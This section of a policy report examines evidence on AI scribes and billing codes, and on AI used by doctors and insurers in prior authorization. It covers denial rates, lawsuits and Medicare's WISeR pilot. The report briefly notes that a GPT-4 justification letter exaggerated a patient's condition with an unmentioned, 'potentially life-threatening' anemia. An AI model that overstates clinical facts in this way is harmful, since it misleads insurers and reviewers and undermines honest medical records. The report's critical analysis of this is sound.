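The best study of the effect on revenue is *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (2026), by Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues from UC San Francisco. They compared 698 doctors who adopted a scribe with 867 who didn't, using about 1.2 million visits between January 2023 and April 2025. They measured revenue in relative value units (RVUs), the points that Medicare assigns to each service and converts into dollars.

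Doctors with a scribe billed 1.81 more RVUs a week than the comparison group (interval 0.86 to 2.75), which UCSF gives as a 5.8 percent increase. That is worth about $3,044 a year at 2025 rates. The increase per visit was only 0.04 RVUs, or about $1.30. Over 100 visits that comes to $130, about the same as billing three or four of them as 99214 instead of 99213. The doctors also had 0.8 more visits a week, which could account for most of the extra revenue. Higher coding therefore seems to be a small part of the gain at this hospital, though the doctors chose whether to adopt the scribe, and those who did may have differed in other ways.

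Insurers did not deny more of these doctors' claims. UCSF announced that revenue rose "without compromising documentation quality", but Holmgren and colleagues did not measure the quality of the notes. Insurers can pay a claim without seeing the note that supports it, so a steady denial rate is weak evidence that the notes are accurate.

Vendors advertise much larger gains. Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026), a report on a workshop with hospitals, insurers and technology companies, cites a hospital system that gained $1,004 per provider per month after it deployed a scribe, about four times the UCSF figure. The $1,004 figure comes from a KLAS Research report on returns from one vendor's product, Suki, and vendors have an incentive to promote their best results.

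*Policy brief*, a December 2025 article on AI scribes and coding, describes how marketing that once promised relief from burnout now promises revenue as well. In a 2025 funding announcement, for example, Ambience Healthcare promoted the way its platform "drives revenue-cycle performance". Hospitals that buy a product for that purpose will probably expect higher billing codes.

Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* looked at six large health systems that had announced they were using AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at the two highest codes rose by 7 to 12 percentage points for established patients and by 12 to 20 points for new patients.

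These numbers can't show what effect the scribes had, because Trilliant Health had no comparison group. It says adoption sped up only in the last two years or so, after most of the period had passed. Coding rules also changed in 2021, partway through the period. An earlier Trilliant Health analysis found that the share of visits billed as 99214 across physician offices in general rose from 38.5 percent in 2018 to 45 percent in 2023. Much of the increase at the six systems would probably have happened without AI.

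### Inflated codes or unrecorded work?

Insurers' strongest claims concern hospital stays, where software that suggests diagnosis codes matters more than scribes do. Insurers typically pay a fixed amount for a stay based on the patient's diagnoses, and an additional diagnosis can move the stay into a higher-paying tier. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents insurers, estimated in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* that inpatient costs per member rose by about 9 percent from 2023 to 2024. It attributed about a fifth of that increase, or nearly 2 percentage points, to more intensive coding without more care.

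The association has also tied the increase to AI in other estimates. In March 2026, BCBSA estimated that AI-enabled coding may account for about $2.3 billion of spending nationwide, most of it on outpatient care and $663 million on hospital stays. In September, it estimated that AI-enabled coding had cost its member plans $942 million over two years (Muoio, 2026, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*). Razia Hashmi, the association's vice president of clinical affairs, asked why two similar hospitals with similar patients would differ. She acknowledged that some of the coding may be correct but thought upcoding was more likely.

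A billing gap between similar hospitals is better evidence than a rising trend, because an aging population affects both hospitals. But the gap doesn't show which hospital codes correctly. The one that bills less may be failing to record real diagnoses.

The association's example of anemia after childbirth has the same problem. BCBSA says many patients with the diagnosis never received treatments such as blood transfusions. But doctors usually treat mild anemia with iron, so a missing transfusion doesn't make the diagnosis false. Hospitals may now be billing for a mild condition they used to ignore.

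Vendors quoted in LaPointe's *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (2026) say they are making up for years in which work went unrecorded. HFMA (2026), a healthcare finance association, reports that a provider-side expert made a similar argument about the March estimate. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that hospital patients are sicker than before, partly because simpler cases have moved to outpatient clinics, and cites a 5 percent rise in hospitals' case-mix index between 2019 and 2024.

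The case-mix index only weakly supports that claim. It is the average payment weight of hospital stays, which depends on the diagnoses that hospitals code. The index would also rise if hospitals coded the same patients more aggressively.

If several hospitals buy software that tends toward higher billing codes, their bills can rise together without anyone conspiring or even noticing. Trilliant Health overlooks this possibility when it says it thinks fraud is an unlikely explanation for its results because fraud would require a conspiracy among vendors or among doctors at unrelated hospitals.

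Billing data alone can't settle the dispute because a claim shows the code but not what happened during the visit. Codes would rise with no extra treatment if better notes captured real work that old notes left out, but also if the software exaggerated. To tell these apart, someone has to compare the code with the visit itself. Trilliant Health points out that scribes make this easier because they create a digital record of the visit. Coders who didn't know the billed code could listen to a random sample of recordings and assign their own. If their codes were consistently lower, the billed codes would be inflated.

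Insurers and providers in the Peterson workshop agreed that coding intensity had risen, according to Axios. The Peterson Health Technology Institute argues that this raises spending whether or not the codes are accurate. Patients or their insurers pay more for the same care. Workshop participants generally supported lowering the price of medical services to compensate.

Some insurers have instead begun "downcoding", automatically paying for a cheaper code than the one the provider billed. The AHA objects that insurers often do this without looking at the medical record, and that providers then have to appeal to get paid. Across-the-board cuts could also hurt practices that never bought the software, which tend to be small, rural or independent, because their payments would fall to offset an increase they didn't contribute to.

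## Prior authorization when doctors and insurers both use AI

Lee expected AI to help both doctors and insurers with prior authorization. Lee and colleagues wrote that GPT-4, besides justifying the runner's blood tests, could fill in the request form from the transcript, the note and the intake form. It might also help the insurer judge the request, "potentially streamlining the entire process". In the book's fictional prologue, a hospital resident asks her phone to justify an expensive antibiotic. Seconds later she has a 300-word justification that summarizes seven studies and warns the insurer that refusing could double the cost.

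Doctors and insurers now both use AI for prior authorization. So far there is little sign that the process takes less time or work, and some sign that each side is using AI against the other.

### From order to appeal

A request can pass through five stages:

1. The doctor orders a test or treatment, and the office checks whether the patient's plan requires approval. Software can look up the plan's rules.
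2. The office fills in the form, writes a justification and attaches records. A language model can draft the text from the clinical note.
3. The insurer compares the request with its coverage criteria. Simple rule-based programs have long issued approvals at this stage. Newer AI can also pick facts out of the records and predict the decision from past ones.
4. The insurer approves the request, asks for more information or denies it. The ordering doctor can sometimes argue the case with a doctor who works for the insurer, in what is called a peer-to-peer review.
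5. The office or the patient appeals a denial. AI can choose which denials are worth appealing and draft the letters, and the insurer can use AI to read them. Patients with private insurance who lose can ask for an independent review.

Insurers, providers and patients all use AI at some point in this process, according to *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a brief from the health policy research organization KFF.

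In Lee's streamlined version, the office's software could send every fact the criteria call for, the insurer's software would find them, and the approval would come back while the patient is still in the room. In Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover 33 million people in the federal program for older and disabled Americans, insurers already approve more than nine in ten requests in full, so much of the current delay is probably avoidable.

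### The case for an arms race

In a 2023 conversation transcribed by Harvard's Countway Library, the physician David Shaywitz objected to Lee that a doctor would send an automated request, the insurer would send back an automated denial, and the dispute would continue through the two systems. Lee agreed that he had a point and passed on an example from Bill Gates, in which GPT-4 expands three bullet points into a flowery email and the recipient uses GPT-4 to reduce it to three again. "If there's AI on both sides, you know, why are we doing it?" Lee asked. He hoped that payment would one day be a seamless part of care, without "the evil kind of incentives on all sides", and called this a societal and business issue.

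That answer is more careful than the book's. Streamlining works if both sides want to reach the right decision cheaply. But an insurer usually saves money when a doctor gives up on a request, and a provider earns money from much of the care it asks for.

An essay in City Journal, written when GPT-4 was new, explains how the hassle of prior authorization holds down spending. If an expensive drug requires a lot of paperwork, doctors try the cheaper one first, and patients who truly need the expensive one can eventually get it. This is frustrating and sometimes keeps people from care they need. Once AI writes requests and appeals for almost nothing, the paperwork no longer limits spending much, and an insurer that wants to limit it has to find another way, such as demanding more evidence or, as the essay suggests, using its own AI to audit requests.

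Appeals could change many outcomes, because people contest few denials but usually succeed when they do. The essay assumes that insurers approve 94 percent of requests, that people appeal 11 percent of denials and that 80 percent of those appeals succeed at least in part. These rates are close to those in Axios' *Medicare Advantage plans denied 2M prior authorization requests* (2023). KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) gives newer rates, with insurers denying 7.7 percent of requests, people appealing 11.5 percent of denials and 80.7 percent of appeals succeeding. The table applies both sets of rates to 1,000 requests.

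| Per 1,000 requests | City Journal's rates | KFF's rates for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Denials | 60 | 77 |
| Appeals | about 7 | about 9 |
| Reversals | about 5 | about 7 |
| Reversals if people appealed every denial with equal success | 48 | about 62 |

At the newer rates, appealing every denial would add about 55 reversals per 1,000 requests, or nearly 3 million a year across Medicare Advantage. Some reversals would be partial. For example, an insurer that first approved 10 of 14 therapy sessions might allow a few more on appeal.

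The extra appeals would probably succeed less often, though, because people now tend to appeal the denials they expect to overturn. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law professor, said on a Stanford Medicine podcast that health systems use AI to find the denials most likely to be overturned. Many don't have the staff to appeal every denial, and those they skip are presumably weaker cases. Some appeals also succeed only because the office supplies a document it left out of the original request. If AI completed those requests properly, these denials would never happen, and the remaining ones would be harder to reverse.

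If the 68 extra appeals succeeded half as often as today's, the total would be about 35 reversals instead of 62. Even 35 may be too high, since only 28.7 percent of first-level appeals succeeded in 2022 in traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, though those appeals were for a different set of services.

The surge in appeals had not happened by 2024. That year, people appealed about the same share of Medicare Advantage denials as in 2023. The share had risen from 7.5 percent in 2019, but most of that rise probably had nothing to do with language models. Patients may be appealing more now. *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials* (Semuels, 2026) encourages them to use AI to contest denials.

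### A persuasive letter proves little

Murray's test letter, which requested a blood thinner for insomnia, shows why an insurer might not trust a well-written request. It made even a specialist in internal medicine check her own knowledge, so an insurer's reviewer with only a few minutes might well have approved it. A detailed letter used to be some evidence that a doctor cared enough about the treatment to spend time arguing for it, but now that AI can write the letter, an insurer can infer very little from it.

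Murray also told Lee and colleagues that the later version of ChatGPT refused, but this offers limited reassurance because the request was absurd and few real ones are. A doctor who exaggerates the symptoms of a patient with the right diagnosis would probably still get an excellent letter. GPT-4's justification for the runner's blood tests already leaned toward exaggeration. It included the same unmentioned anemia as the revised note and described it as potentially life-threatening.

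Insurers therefore have good reason to check the letter against the patient's record, and AI makes that easier too. A physician mentioned in GZERO Media's *Your new insurance advocate is AI* tells his AI tool to make his letters four times longer so that insurers waste time on them. But an insurer with a language model can summarize a long letter in seconds, so the tactic mostly slows down insurers whose staff still read the letters themselves.

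### What doctors report

Doctors have not noticed much relief. In the 2025 survey by the American Medical Association (AMA), 1,000 physicians reported completing an average of 40 prior authorization requests a week, which took them and their staff 13 hours, or about 20 minutes per request. The work also took 13 hours a week in the previous survey, described in the AMA's *Physicians concerned AI increases prior authorization denials*.

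In each survey, about three-quarters of doctors said denials had increased over the previous five years, and in the latest one, six in ten worried that AI would increase them further. These are doctors' impressions, and the AMA campaigns against excessive prior authorization. The denial rate in Medicare Advantage did not rise steadily. Insurers denied 7.4 percent of requests in 2022, 6.4 percent in 2023 and 7.7 percent in 2024.

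The published results also don't separate practices that use AI for their requests from those that don't, so AI may be saving some practices time. But if AI had already streamlined the process nationwide, the 13 hours should have started to fall.

In *Latest prior auth survey shows promised reform remains elusive*, the AMA's leadership asks for streamlined, automated systems that work the same way for every insurer. The AMA objects to unsupervised algorithms that replace a clinician's judgment about an individual patient, not to automation itself.

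### What insurers disclose

Most insurers use AI, but fewer use it for prior authorization. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents state regulators, surveyed 93 insurers in 16 states, and 84 percent said they used AI or machine learning for some task. Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* reports that 37 percent of the large health insurers in the association's 2024 survey used it for prior authorization. These figures don't show whether insurers use AI to speed up approvals or to find reasons for refusing.

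Many insurers don't document how accurate their models are or test them for bias, according to Stanford HAI. This matters because a model trained on past decisions can learn the mistakes in them. In KFF Health News' *As AI Makes More Health Coverage Decisions, the Risks to Patients Grow*, Mello warns that AI could replicate a bad human system or make it worse, although her team also found "real positives".

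Federal rules now require insurers to publish more about their decisions. Hughes (2026), in *Prior authorization denials vary widely among insurers, first-of-its-kind data shows*, reports that denial rates in 2025 ranged from 2 percent to 25 percent. These differences probably depend largely on which services each insurer requires prior authorization for and how strictly it applies its criteria. Denial rates alone can't show what AI contributed.

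### The lawsuits

Healthcare Brew's *The AI arms race between insurers, providers has begun* (2025) reports that patients have sued UnitedHealth, Cigna and Humana, alleging that the companies' algorithms denied care without human oversight.

The UnitedHealth case concerns nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need nursing or rehabilitation care after a hospital stay. The plaintiffs say the company used these estimates to cut off coverage against doctors' advice. UnitedHealth replies that the tool is a guide for planning care and does not make coverage decisions. The plaintiffs also allege a 90 percent error rate, based on how often patients win their appeals. That rate can't be applied to all denials, because few patients appeal and those who do probably have stronger cases.

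The Cigna case concerns PxDx, which checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one for which Cigna covers the test. The plaintiffs say Cigna's doctors then rejected mismatched claims in batches without opening the patients' files. Cigna replies that PxDx is simple sorting software, not AI, and that it applies to bills for care patients have already received. If so, PxDx could leave patients with a bill but could not delay their treatment. The allegation is still relevant to prior authorization because a doctor can also sign those denials without really reviewing them.

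The class actions were still in court in May 2026, according to KFF. The Labor Department has settled a related case against a large claims administrator accused of using an automated process to deny claims in bulk. The settlement created a fund to compensate patients.

### Medicare's own experiment

The closest thing to a direct test is a federal pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). Traditional Medicare seldom requires prior authorization, but in January 2026 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began requiring it for 13 services in six states and hired technology companies to review the requests with AI. According to *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026), officials chose services they consider prone to fraud or misuse, such as spinal injections for back pain.

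CMS had some reason to expect savings. An earlier prior authorization program for non-emergency ambulance rides saved Medicare about $650 million over four years.

In Texas, about 62 percent of WISeR requests were approved at first, and the share rose to 84 percent after physicians reviewed the rest. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* cites these figures from the Washington Post. The remaining 16 percent is about twice the denial rate in Medicare Advantage but lower than the 22.9 percent that traditional Medicare denied in 2024 under its older programs, which cover different services.

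Other vendors may be stricter. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained records showing that two companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix, denied more requests than it approved, and CMS required it to submit a corrective action plan.

Hospitals also report long delays. Patients in Washington State waited two to four times longer for the affected procedures, according to hospital data published by Sen. Cantwell's office, which opposes the pilot. CMS's standard for a routine request is three days, but the University of Washington's health system reported average waits of 15 to 20 days, according to RISE's *Another report finds WISeR pilot causing longer delays, higher costs*. Tahir describes an Oklahoma rancher who drove 10 hours over two trips to get one injection because he learned only at the clinic that he now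 needed approval.

WISeR added prior authorization where none had been required, so it can't show whether AI reviewers are slower than human reviewers would have been. Much of the published evidence comes from critics. CMS could help by publishing more of its own data, but in a June letter from Rep. DelBene's office (2026), House Democrats were still asking it for basic figures on waiting times, denials and appeals.

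The way CMS pays the vendors is a more general worry. According to CMS, a vendor can earn money for a denial only if the request fails Medicare's criteria and the denial isn't reversed on resubmission or appeal. That condition would discourage bad denials if doctors challenged most of them. But in 2022, people appealed only 6.4 percent of traditional Medicare's prior authorization denials, though doctors may resubmit requests more often than they appeal.

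The WISeR pilot may not last. Georgetown CHIR describes a lawsuit over the pilot's hurried start, as well as later changes to the pilot and its possible repeal. An attempt in Congress to block its funding had already failed, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model*.

So far the evidence fits an arms race better than streamlining. Each side has adopted AI for its own purposes, and no study in this report shows that using it on both sides has raised approval rates, shortened waits or saved staff time. The evidence for an arms race is still fairly weak, because the best appeals data stop in 2024 and none of it isolates the effect of AI. *The AI Arms Race in Administrative Health Care* (2026), a KFF podcast with the head of the Peterson Health Technology Institute, leaves open whether AI lowers spending or "just speeds up the fight over the dollar".

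### Letting software approve but not deny

New federal rules could still help streamline prior authorization, as Lee envisions. *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox* (Kuzma, 2026) reports that since January 2026, Medicare Advantage plans and certain other insurers have had seven calendar days to answer a standard request, down from 14, and 72 hours to answer an urgent one. From January 2027 they must also support electronic exchange of prior authorization information in a standard form. This exchange may streamline the process more than better letters do. If an insurer's software can get a test result straight from the patient's record, nobody needs to write a persuasive paragraph about it or wonder whether that paragraph is true.

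Automatic approval is a much safer use of that data than automatic denial. A mistaken approval costs the insurer money and may expose a patient to unnecessary care, but a mistaken denial can delay care the patient needs, and nearly nine in ten Medicare Advantage denials go unchallenged.

The law increasingly reflects this difference. Medicare Advantage plans may not decide medical necessity with an algorithm that ignores the patient's circumstances, and a health professional must review any denial based on medical necessity. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, reserves such denials for licensed clinicians but lets insurers use AI to help process requests. Illinois requires a "clinical peer" to make the decision, and Texas lets its insurance commissioner inspect the automated systems. None of these rules stops an insurer from using software to approve straightforward requests.

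Federal law would probably override state AI rules for health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most workers with insurance through their jobs. The Trump administration also wants Congress to preempt many state AI laws, and it is unclear which patient protections would survive.

Requiring a human decision helps only if the person actually makes one. About 60 insurers pledged in 2025 to have qualified clinicians review every denial based on medical necessity, but only 24 percent of doctors in the AMA survey said this happened consistently. A reviewer working through requests that software has already marked for denial is much like a doctor signing the day's twentieth AI-drafted note, except that the reviewer has never met the patient. The Texas figures are more encouraging, since physicians there approved 22 of every 38 requests that had failed at first, which means at least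 some of them were making their own decisions.
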